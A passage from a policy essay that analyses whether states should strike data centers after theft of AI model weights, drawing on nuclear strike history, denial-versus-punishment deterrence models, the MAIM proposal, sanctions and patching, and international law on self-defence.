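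The loss of inspections is itself a cost of the bombing. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in November that the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium for a year and a half, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. A government worried about a rival's bomb needs time to react as well as delay:

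time to react = time the rival needs − time before anyone notices

Suppose the rival needs four months and inspectors would notice within two weeks, leaving the government three and a half months to react. A strike raises the time needed to ten months, but the inspectors lose access and nobody notices for eight months. The strike has slowed the rival's programme but cut the government's time to react to two months.

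This drawback would be smaller after a weight theft, because no inspectors would be counting the thief's copies anyway. A strike could still make the thief hide computers it had operated openly.

### Skill that documents do not carry

Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings have made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

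The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi studied the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge in the 1990s. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by working alongside somebody who has it, or through their own trial and error.

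MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example was the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. Its physicists at first expected that making enough plutonium or enriched uranium would be hard and that designing the bomb would be simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons and never passed on their skills, the world could in a limited sense "uninvent" the bomb.

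A weights file fits neither category neatly. Anyone can store and copy it, but nobody wrote down most of what it contains. The engineers who trained a model could not list the rules by which it finds a mistake in a program. The model acquired that skill in training, and the file contains it. Stealing the weights is close to copying the skill of an experienced weapons designer, which no spy at Los Alamos could do, and the thief can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

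The thief still relies on its engineers' tacit knowledge of how to keep thousands of chips working together and recognise when a training run is going wrong. After a strike, the engineers might lose some of this skill if they had no large machines to work on for a year or two, but they would keep much of it through a shorter interruption.

### Uranium and centrifuges, weights and chips

In Iran's nuclear programme, centrifuges are the machines and enriched uranium is their product. Someone who steals a model already has the product, the weights, but needs machines to use it.

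| | Can the owner copy it? | Does using it consume it? | When does the owner need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | No | Yes | To build each bomb |
| Centrifuges | No, only build more | No | Until there is enough uranium |
| Weights | Yes, in minutes | No | Whenever the model runs |
| Accelerators | No, only buy or make more | No | Whenever the model runs |

Uranium that survives a strike can make only a limited number of bombs. Iran's stock could make about ten, and Iran would have to enrich more uranium to make more. The stock could also be seized, and American officials have considered ground raids to retrieve uranium from Isfahan. Under an agreement, inspectors could weigh what was left. By contrast, one surviving copy of a model's weights is enough to run the model on every chip the thief has, and handing over one drive would not show that no copies remain on others.

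Accelerators are in one respect a better target than centrifuges. A state that has finished enriching its uranium can lose every centrifuge and still have the material for a bomb. A thief needs chips whenever it runs the stolen model, so a strike can take away some use of the model however long ago the theft took place.

Small remnants also matter less with compute than with enrichment. A few surviving centrifuge cascades could enrich enough uranium for one bomb, which the strike was meant to prevent, and one bomb could change a war. A thief with sixteen surviving accelerators could do real damage through hacking, but not on that scale.

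Delay can also make a stolen model much less valuable, which is not true of a bomb. If the thief cannot use the model until two years later than planned, it may be little better than what anyone can download by then.

One lesson from the nuclear cases that carries over well is that a state that has lost machines to bombs will try to rebuild in secret. A few servers fit in a basement, so a thief could easily resume small-scale use undetected. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would be much harder to conceal because it draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as a small city.

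An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep attacking. It took several attacks to end heavy water production at Vemork, and in the simulation of strikes on AI programmes, destroying compute repeatedly had a much larger effect than destroying it once. But repeated strikes also have limits, as Iran shows, because what survives the first ones tends to be deeper, more scattered or unknown to the attacker.

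The withdrawal of foreign suppliers helped Israel in 1981, but it would help less reliably after a strike on compute. A small state that imports all its chips might find that nobody will sell to it after a strike. China is already under export controls and makes some of its own chips, so it would probably lose few more suppliers.

### When a delay is worth having

Braut-Hegghammer asked in the Belfer Center brief, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" The value of a delay depends on how whoever carried out the strike uses it. A victim of weight theft might use the time to improve its own security, fix weaknesses in the networks the thief is likely to attack, or try to negotiate limits while the thief is weak.

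If one of these jobs, such as replacing insecure software in hospitals and power companies, would take two years, a six-month delay allows time for a quarter of the work. That may still be worthwhile if the most vulnerable systems come first. But a government with no specific work planned for the six months will probably face the same threat from the thief when they end.

The Iranian case is discouraging. For much of the time after June 2025, the Western powers asked for inspections that Iran refused, and within nine months the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. American analysts concluded in July 2026 that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

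A strike must also lower the target's means by more than it raises its determination, or there will be no delay to use. If the pace of a programme depends on both, then roughly:

new pace ÷ old pace = m × d

Here m is the fraction of the target's resources that survives the strike, and d is the share of those resources the target then gives to the programme, divided by the share it gave before. The strike slows the programme only if m × d is below 1.

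A strike can slow a thief's progress or speed it up, depending on how much compute the thief was already giving the stolen model. Suppose a thief loses 90% of its compute, so that m is 0.1, and then gives 90% of what remains to the stolen model. If it had been giving the model half of its compute before the strike, d is 1.8 and the pace falls to 18% of what it was. If it had been giving the model only 5%, d is 18 and the pace rises to 180%.

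The attacker can estimate m fairly well from the number of chips it expects to destroy, but d depends on decisions that the target's leaders have not yet made. Israel thought in 1981 that it was attacking a weapons programme. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Saddam had not yet committed to one, and the raid helped persuade him to.

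## Denial and punishment as reasons to retaliate

A government that threatens to bomb data centers if anyone steals its model hopes the threat will prevent the theft. If the theft happens anyway, the government has to decide whether the strike is still worth carrying out. A good reason for making the threat may not be a good reason for carrying it out, and people who say a strike would be "only punishment" often confuse the two kinds of reason.

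### The terms in Snyder and Schelling

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the distinction between denial and punishment around 1960, when the main worry was a Soviet attack on Western Europe. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder listed four things that a possible attacker weighs: how much it values the objective, what it would suffer from each possible response, how likely each response is, and how likely it is to win the objective despite that response. Deterrence by denial mainly lowers the attacker's estimate of its chance of winning, as when an army at the border makes it doubt that it can take the territory. Deterrence by punishment mainly raises the harm the attacker expects to suffer. Nuclear missiles aimed at its cities may not stop an invasion, but the harm they threaten can outweigh the value of the territory.

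Snyder reserved the word "defense" for reducing one's own losses after deterrence has failed. A strike after a theft cannot deter that theft. But if the strike takes away something the thief would have used against the victim, it is defense in Snyder's sense, and it may be worth doing even if no future thief learns of it.

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966) for using threats or force to make an opponent do something. A deterrent threat can stand for years because the opponent has to make the first move, but a compellent threat needs either a deadline or harm that starts immediately and stops when the opponent gives in. Schelling distinguished both from brute force, which doesn't depend on the opponent's cooperation. Destroying the only drive that holds a stolen file would be brute force, whereas bombing data centers until the thief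 hands over the drive would be compellence.

### Why "cannot deny" does not mean "punishment"

A strike that takes away part of the thief's gain has denied that part, even if the thief later recovers. Suppose a stolen model is worth 10 units a month to the thief until it becomes obsolete after ten months, so the theft is worth 100 in all. If a strike stops the thief from using the model for the two months it takes to replace every machine, the thief recovers completely but has permanently lost 20. A strike at the start of the ninth month would also remove 20, and no strike could remove more by then because only two months of use would remain.

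A strike can both deny and punish, because the data centers that run the stolen model may also run a bank's payments and a ministry's email. If a strike does 20 units of harm by denying use of the model and 75 by damaging systems unrelated to the theft, about a fifth of the total 95 is denial and the rest is punishment.

How much of a strike's harm is denial and how much is punishment depends on what the thief wanted the weights for. Suppose a strike doesn't affect small-scale uses such as hacking but removes three-quarters of the value of large-scale research. A thief that values hacking at 80 and research at 20 loses 15 of the weights' total value of 100, while one that values hacking at 20 and research at 80 loses 60. If the thief wanted the weights only for hacking, the strike denies it nothing and is only punishment.

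So the inference from "a strike cannot deny" to "a strike is punishment" holds for some thieves but not others. Its defenders could argue more modestly that partial denial is too little to deter theft. That is a better argument, but it depends on how much a strike would deny and how much denial it takes to deter a thief.

### The thief's calculation

Suppose a government is deciding whether to steal a model. Let B be the gain it expects, K the cost of stealing, and q the chance that the victim retaliates. If retaliation comes, it removes a share d of the gain and imposes an added cost C. The thief can expect to lose K for certain, and dB + C with probability q. It does better to leave the model alone if those losses are at least as large as the gain:

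q(dB + C) + K ≥ B

Snyder's four considerations are the value of the objective (B), what the attacker would suffer (C), the likelihood of the response (q), and how much of the objective the response would take away (d).

If a thief spends 5 to steal a model worth 100, and a retaliatory strike removes a fifth of that value, the thief still gains 75. When retaliation is certain, the added punishment must therefore reach 75 to cancel the gain. When the chance of retaliation is only 0.3, it must reach about 297, nearly three times what the model is worth to the thief.

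| Chance of retaliation | Added cost needed if it removes 20% of the gain | If it removes 50% | If it removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 138 | 108 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 297 | 267 | 227 |
| 0.1 | 930 | 900 | 860 |

Partial denial still helps, because each point of gain that a strike removes reduces the punishment the victim has to threaten by one point. When retaliation is certain, a strike that removes half the gain lowers the added cost needed from 75 to 45.

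When retaliation is doubtful, more thorough denial helps much less than a more believable threat. At a 0.3 chance of retaliation, raising denial from 20% to 90% lowers the required punishment from 297 to 227. Keeping denial at 20% and doubling the chance of retaliation to 0.6 lowers it from 297 to 138.

Even complete denial deters poorly on its own. A strike that removed the entire gain but added no further punishment would deter this thief only if the chance of retaliation were at least 95%. A thief that loses everything it stole is worse off only by the small amount it spent on the theft, so it has little reason not to try.

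Unlike either kind of threat, better security raises K, the cost of stealing, which the thief bears whether or not anyone retaliates. If K rose from 5 to 50, the punishment needed to deter theft at a 0.3 chance of retaliation would fall from 297 to 147.

The formula is a simplification, because no government acts purely by calculation or has a single set of preferences. A leader who thinks that falling behind in AI would end the regime may set B so high that no credible punishment could match it. Others may set it lower than Western analysts assume. A threat can still be useful without stopping every theft, because it may deter leaders who are undecided.

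### Strikes to prevent a breakthrough

The best-known proposal for threatening data centers aims to prevent a breakthrough, and theft plays a very different part in it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes relations among the great powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

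The possible measures form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers to wider hostilities. Stealing weights is a form of espionage, so it belongs near the bottom. But an unsigned comment below Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written as if by one of the paper's authors, calls weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between states. The commenter also lists projects whose weights are harder to steal among the developments that could upset the balance.

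This reverses the usual view of theft. If stealing a rival's model is a mild way to keep that rival from dominating everyone else, then a state that responds with air strikes is escalating from the mildest measure to nearly the most severe.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended MAIM against several critics. They wrote that it "doesn't depend on retaliation", since a state sabotages a project when it sees an imminent threat, not in response to an attack. It doesn't depend on attribution either. They compared MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

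MAIM therefore gives no reason to bomb a thief for the theft itself. It would apply if the thief used the stolen model for what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. The purpose of a strike would then be denial, because a recursion needs large amounts of compute, which a strike can remove. The same reasoning would apply to anyone who had built the model themselves.

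The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that even a credible threat of this kind might not deter. As Hendrycks and Khoja report the argument, a state loses its project whether it halts or its rivals sabotage it, so it has little reason to halt. This is the problem with complete denial in the formula above. If losing the project is the worst that can happen, a state should carry on unless it is almost sure to be stopped.

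Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody ever attacked, which would leave less for research. In the formula, this raises K. They also expect early, milder sabotage to show how far the other side is prepared to go, and a rival that ignores it reveals its intentions. These arguments suggest that the threat would slow a rival and make its intentions clearer, but they are weaker evidence that the rival would stop.

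Wildeford and Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government can see missiles coming and usually knows who launched them, but there is no equally clear moment when an AI project becomes intolerable. They also doubt that strikes would work reliably, since a state can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. And a state that attacks a nuclear power's data centers must fear retaliation. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and think a missile strike on a data center would probably be even riskier.

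Their article cites theft as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would give one country control of the world. If China could steal the leading American model, it could stay competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. Hendrycks and Khoja make a related point about Russia, which they say might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A policy that made theft impossible could then make war more likely, at least with a country that had no other way to keep up. Less theft may therefore not always mean more safety, though this is hardly a reason to leave models poorly protected.

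Wildeford and Delaney also sketch an alternative in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack and hardens its projects against such attacks. They call this risky. If weight theft counted as a maiming attack, as the commenter suggests, the commitment would cover theft too, though Wildeford and Delaney do not say it should.

A government that threatened strikes both to deny a capability and to punish theft would weaken its threat against theft. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the United States will bomb its data centers to prevent a breakthrough, whether or not it steals. If stealing raises that chance to 0.3, it adds only 0.1 to the rival's risk of suffering C. With the other numbers unchanged, the punishment needed to deter the theft rises from about 297 to 890. Schelling stressed that a threat needs an accompanying assurance,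 so that the opponent believes it will be spared if it behaves.

### Stokes's report

A newer proposal has the same preventive purpose. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper discusses what the United States could do if China were about to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks.

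Most of the press coverage was about bombing, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). The report's own summary is more cautious, recommending an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene". The options include diplomacy, espionage, sabotage and strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes was less hopeful about bombing. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the report's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, went further and called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb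 data centers over how China might use them in future.

In Stokes's scenario, China would trigger a strike by having AGI or being close to it. Stealing American weights would matter only if it brought China to that point.

The report discusses theft by the United States, recommending that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stokes thinks China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify this. A government planning such a theft should be careful about declaring that stealing weights warrants an air strike, because China could cite the declaration to justify striking data centers in Virginia.

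Frelinger and Mueller (2026) share this fear of a race, but in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* they propose instead to make the American AI industry harder to disable. If an attack would achieve little, a rival has less reason to try one. A thief could likewise spread its machines over many sites and keep spares. A strike would then remove a smaller share of the thief's gain, and any threat against it would have to rely more on punishment.

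### Carrying out the threat after a theft

Whether to strike after a theft depends on a different sum. Let V be the harm to itself that the victim would avert by striking, R the value of being known to carry out its threats, and E the expected cost of striking, including the risk of war. The strike is worthwhile if:

V + R > E

Suppose the strike would spare the victim 30 units of harm but cause it 80 in expected harm because of the risk of war. The victim should strike only if the benefit to its reputation is worth more than 50. The thief can make the same calculation before the theft. If it concludes that the victim will back down, q falls towards zero and the size of the threatened punishment hardly matters.

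Partial denial is more useful here than the thief's formula alone suggests. A strike that stops half of a dangerous research programme protects the victim even if nobody else sees it, whereas a purely punitive strike gives no protection and can be justified only by reputation. Snyder similarly argued that an attacker judges a threat of denial mostly by the defender's capabilities and a threat of punishment mostly by the defender's intentions. Suppose that raising denial from 20% to 50% also doubles the chance of retaliation, from 0.3 to 0.6. The punishment needed then falls from 297 to 108. Only 30 points of that drop come directly from taking away more of the gain, and the rest comes from the threat being easier to believe.

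Retaliation builds the victim's reputation only if other governments know the reason for it. If the theft is secret and the victim bombs a data center without explaining why, they will see an unprovoked attack. The victim has to announce that somebody stole its model and persuade people that it has the right culprit. Proving who did it in public is harder than working it out. The American government usually works out who was behind a major cyber operation, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society.

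These difficulties explain how q can be low even for a government that means what it says. Suppose the victim has a 75% chance of noticing the theft, an 80% chance of then identifying the thief confidently enough to act, and a 50% chance of then going through with a strike. The overall chance of retaliation is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.3. Tougher speeches can affect only the chance that the victim goes through with a strike once it has identified the thief.

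Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't always need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test where that threshold lies. But everybody would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a thief can copy model weights and wait to see whether anybody noticed. The thief is then unsure whether there will be any response, as well as what it would be.

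A victim that threatened strikes and then did nothing would also make its other threats less credible. This gives it a reason to strike once it has made the threat, but also a reason to avoid making the threat in the first place.

### Demanding that the thief delete the file

A government might hope that a strike, or the threat of another, would make the thief delete the stolen weights. The thief knows where all the copies are, so this kind of compellence could in principle eliminate every copy, which bombing cannot do.

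But the victim could not verify the deletion, just as it could not confirm that a strike had destroyed every copy. The thief would gain nothing by deleting the weights, because the victim would still suspect it of keeping a copy, and it would risk little by lying. Even the thief's leaders might not know whether every copy was gone, since an engineer could have kept one.

The victim would do better to demand something it can check, such as an end to a hacking campaign or inspections of the thief's large data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers as ways to verify agreements. Measures like these might keep a thief from running a stolen model on 100,000 accelerators, but compellence, like denial, would miss two servers in a basement.

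Bombing is also poorly suited to bargaining. Punishment used to compel an opponent is meant to stop when the opponent gives in, but the victim of the theft cannot give back a data center it has destroyed. It can only promise to spare the next one. If it destroyed all the thief's large data centers on the first night, it would have done the most it could to deny the gain, but it would have little compute left to threaten.

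### If the thief threatens to publish

The thief can also threaten to publish the weights online if anyone bombs its data centers. This would be easy to do and hard to stop, since the thief needs only one surviving copy and a few hours of internet access.

The victim's developer would face competitors selling its own model at the price of electricity. Criminal groups that could never have broken into a frontier lab could download the model and remove its refusals. These losses add to E in the victim's calculation, and they could easily outweigh the 30 or so that a partly successful strike might save.

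A strike also gives the thief less to lose by publishing the weights. Before the strike, the thief has a secret advantage and the chips to exploit it. If the strike destroys nine-tenths of those chips, secrecy is worth much less to the thief, and publishing would at least deprive the victim of its own advantage. Other people would then improve the model, and the thief could use their improvements for free.

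The thief may hesitate to publish the weights. Its own banks and ministries run on software as vulnerable as anyone else's, and publication would give its dissidents and neighbours a powerful hacking tool. It would also be admitting the theft. It could use the threat only once, because after the weights are public the victim has nothing more to fear from publication. An authoritarian government that spends heavily on controlling information may also dislike the idea of its citizens having an unrestricted frontier model.

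The threat to publish the weights weakens as the model ages. If free models match the stolen one within about seven months, publishing it after that would do the victim very little harm. But a strike that late would also deprive the thief of little, which limits how much the weaker threat helps the victim.

Publishing the weights is probably most dangerous when the model can do something few people should be able to do, such as help design a biological weapon. The victim and the thief then both have an interest in keeping the weights secret, and a strike that risked their release could leave the victim worse off than the theft did.

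### Punishing without bombs

If the aim is to punish, it isn't obvious why compute should be the target. Punishment works by hurting something the thief values, and a government values many things more than its data centers. One argument for choosing compute is that the response would match the offence. Ukraine, for example, presented its strikes on Yandex as a reply in kind to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Another argument is that destroying compute would also take away some of the thief's gain.

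But many of the people those strikes hurt were ordinary customers with no say in the war. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of twentieth-century air campaigns, concluded that bombing civilians to make them suffer rarely made their governments give in, while bombing that thwarted a government's military plans sometimes did. Pape was writing about compellence, and deterrence may be different because threatening suffering can work better than inflicting it. Still, his finding counts against a strike that would do nothing except cause suffering.

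Sanctions are milder than a strike, but the threat of them is more credible. Suppose the victim would certainly impose them on any thief it identified. If the chances of detecting the theft and identifying the thief are still 0.75 and 0.8, the chance of retaliation is 0.6, twice that of a strike the victim would carry out only half the time. Because sanctions remove none of the thief's gain, they must inflict a loss of about 158 to deter the theft. That is a large loss, but the strike would have to inflict a loss of 297 on top of any gain it removed.

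Sanctions also suit compellence better, since a government can lift them when the thief complies. But China, the most likely thief, is already under many sanctions, including years of chip export controls, and each new restriction leaves fewer to threaten. China can also respond with restrictions of its own.

Indictments are even easier for a government to use. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. None has stood trial, but the charges made detailed evidence public. In September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, President Xi and President Obama agreed that neither country would steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014.

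It is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to American pressure. It began before the agreement, and FireEye thought that China's own military reforms had also played a part. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The episode suggests that exposure and threatened sanctions can together change a great power's behaviour for a while. A frontier model may be worth far more to China than the designs and price lists its hackers were taking in 2014, so the same measures might achieve less today.

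Gekker and colleagues recommend this kind of response. They want the United States to commit in advance to specific consequences for weight theft, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. They do not mention strikes. Of the proposals discussed here, theirs deals most directly with what a government should do after a theft, whereas MAIM and Stokes's report are about stopping a rival's breakthrough.

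Their plan has two parts. A detailed and mostly classified policy would set out how government departments should respond to different kinds of attack, and a shorter public statement would warn adversaries of consequences without specifying them all. No American office is currently responsible for this work. They also warn that declaring AI companies to be strategic assets could advertise the companies' value and weaknesses. They aim to make hostile acts less frequent and less severe, and do not expect perfect deterrence.

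If a public statement left out strikes, leaders could still order them, but they would not have staked the country's reputation on an act they may well decide against when the time comes.

### Fixing the flaws a thief would exploit

The victim can also make the stolen model less useful to the thief. If the thief wants to break into networks, for example, the victim can repair those networks first. This form of denial requires no bombing, and it doesn't depend on q because it works even if the victim never discovers the theft.

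If repairs cut the thief's expected gain from 100 to 60, the punishment needed to deter the theft falls from about 297 to about 171. This assumes a 0.3 chance of retaliation and a strike that still removes a fifth of the gain.

A developer whose weights have been stolen has an unusual advantage because it still has the model. It can run the model on its own country's software and find many of the flaws that the thief is likely to find. It won't find all of them, since two runs of the same model can find different flaws, and the thief may look at programs that the developer didn't think to check.

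Anthropic began a similar programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026, although nobody had stolen its model. It judged Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave selected organisations access so that they would have time to secure their software before attackers had a model as good.

Fixing the flaws turned out to be harder than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a count that the security firm VulnCheck had made from Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. Many of the maintainers are volunteers, and after they write a fix, every hospital and water company that uses the program still has to install it.

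At that rate of repair, a thief with the same model would still have many unpatched vulnerabilities to exploit. Funding maintainers and using AI systems to write and test repairs would both raise the rate. Repairs would not stop a thief from using the model to design weapons or automate research, because those uses don't depend on software flaws. They work best against hacking, which is the use that a strike on data centers is least able to stop.

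## What the law on the use of force says about a strike that cannot deny

International law sometimes allows a state to use force to stop an attack, but not to punish one. A strike that only punishes the thief is therefore very hard to justify. A strike that prevents the thief from using the stolen weights might count as self-defence, but only if the theft was an armed attack, and copying a file is probably not one.

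### The ban on force and its main exception

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars member states from "the threat or use of force" against one another. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions that allow a state to use force on another's territory: that state's consent, the Security Council's authorisation, and self-defence. A state that stole the weights will not consent to a strike, and China or Russia could veto any authorisation, so the case for a strike would have to rest on self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires a state that relies on it to report its actions to the Council immediately.

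The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted this exception narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had backed rebels in Nicaragua and mined its ports. It said it was defending El Salvador, where rebels had received weapons from Nicaragua. The Court held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force", judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks, and that supplying weapons to rebels does not. A response must also be necessary and proportionate. The American measures were not necessary, because they began months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive.

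The International Court of Justice (2003) was just as demanding in *Oil Platforms*. A missile hit an American-flagged tanker in the Persian Gulf in 1987, and a mine damaged an American warship in 1988. The United States responded each time by attacking Iranian oil platforms, which it said Iran used to watch ships and launch attacks. The Court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for the missile or the mine. Other mines found nearby had Iranian serial numbers, but the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also doubted that attacking the platforms was necessary, since the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on them. It found the wider naval operation in 1988, which destroyed two Iranian frigates, out of proportion to one damaged ship and no deaths. The Court added that the requirement of necessity is "strict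 and objective", so a government's sincere belief that it had to act is not enough.

A victim of weight theft would struggle to meet this standard. In court, it would have to prove who took the weights, probably with evidence its intelligence agencies would rather keep secret. It would then have to explain why it had to bomb that particular data center.

### Reprisals and countermeasures

An armed reprisal is force that a state uses to punish an earlier wrong or discourage another. In a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, the UN General Assembly said states must refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force". The International Court of Justice relied on this declaration in *Nicaragua* as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Most international lawyers accept that armed reprisals are unlawful in peacetime.

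International law allows countermeasures, in which a wronged state temporarily breaks one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer, for example by suspending a trade agreement. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), countermeasures must aim to make the wrongdoer comply with the law, must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and may not involve force. NATO members that have published their views also say that countermeasures are for inducing compliance and not for punishment, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* (2026). Bombing a data center is irreversible, and it does not qualify as a countermeasure because it is a use of force.

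The Charter's ban on threats complicates deterrence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is unlawful too. A government might therefore break the Charter simply by announcing that it would punish weight theft with air strikes.

### Whether stealing weights is an armed attack

Most countries punish foreign spies at home and send their own abroad, and international law largely does not regulate peacetime spying. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by a group of legal experts, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not "per se violate international law", though the method might. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, cites this as the traditional view. It also quotes a similar position from the United States, the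 most likely victim of weight theft, that a remote operation on computers in another country does not automatically break international law.

The centre has also analysed a hypothetical case much like weight theft. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a foreign military unit steals hundreds of terabytes of trade secrets and other data from technology companies, with help from an insider and a diplomat. The victim state takes more than a year to establish who did it, then expels diplomats and indicts members of the unit. The analysis finds these responses lawful, but it finds no general ban on economic espionage. The diplomat clearly broke diplomatic law, but the officers who hacked from their own country did not make their state liable in the same way.

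If a thief stole weights entirely by remote hacking, the victim might not be entitled even to countermeasures, which require a prior breach of international law. It could still take unfriendly but lawful steps such as sanctions. France takes the stricter view that any unauthorised penetration of a state's systems breaches its sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) says governments hesitate over such a rule because it would protect them from foreign intrusion but also limit their own operations abroad. The paper counts model weights among the things that states now want to control in the name of AI sovereignty. But even if every government adopted the French view, the theft would justify only countermeasures, not bombing.

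The threshold for an armed attack is much higher. An opinion article in The National (2026) puts shutting down an electricity grid in winter in the same category as a missile strike, but says that espionage and data theft "are not force". CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* says that a lack of destructive effects weighs strongly against calling a cyber operation an armed attack. Stealing weights destroys nothing, since the developer still has its model.

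A government could argue that the harm from the theft is severe even though nothing is broken. The Tallinn experts did not settle whether a cyber operation with grave but non-physical effects could be an armed attack. Many NATO allies would also consider serious economic harm in deciding whether an operation amounts to force. Unlike most states, the United States doesn't require an armed attack to be graver than other uses of force, but the theft would still have to count as force.

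State practice is against this argument. The Soviet theft of atomic bomb designs from Los Alamos was probably as damaging as any theft of information in history, and the American and British governments responded by prosecuting the spies. In 2015, after hackers stole the personal records of more than 21 million people from an American government agency, the director of national intelligence said the United States would have done the same given the chance.

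### Stopping what the thief might do next

If the theft isn't an armed attack, the victim could claim self-defense against an attack the thief is about to make with the model. In *Nicaragua*, the Court left open whether a state may act before an attack begins. Many governments and lawyers accept that it may if the attack is imminent. In the classic formula, written in the 1840s by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming", with no time for deliberation.

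Some lawyers now interpret imminence more loosely. Most of the Tallinn experts would let a state act in its last window of opportunity, when an attacker has clearly committed itself to an armed attack and waiting would leave the victim unable to defend itself. Even under this test, the thief must have decided on a particular attack. Corn and Jensen accept self-defence against imminent attacks, but think it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would qualify as one. Their reasoning should apply equally to a model that China stole.

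If the victim learns that the thief will use the stolen model next week to shut down power stations in midwinter, that could well count as an imminent armed attack. But the thief could run the campaign from two surviving servers, and a strike that cannot stop the attack does not meet the legal requirement of necessity. The victim would also have to show why disconnecting or repairing the power stations' systems would not be enough.

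A strike on data centers is least effective against the use that comes closest to an imminent attack. It is much better at stopping large-scale research, but such research is the hardest use to call an imminent attack. A thief that uses 10,000 agents to design better missiles has not attacked anyone, and may never do so.

Timing causes a similar problem. The nuclear cases suggest that early strikes cause the most delay, but a claim of self-defence is strongest when the threat is imminent.

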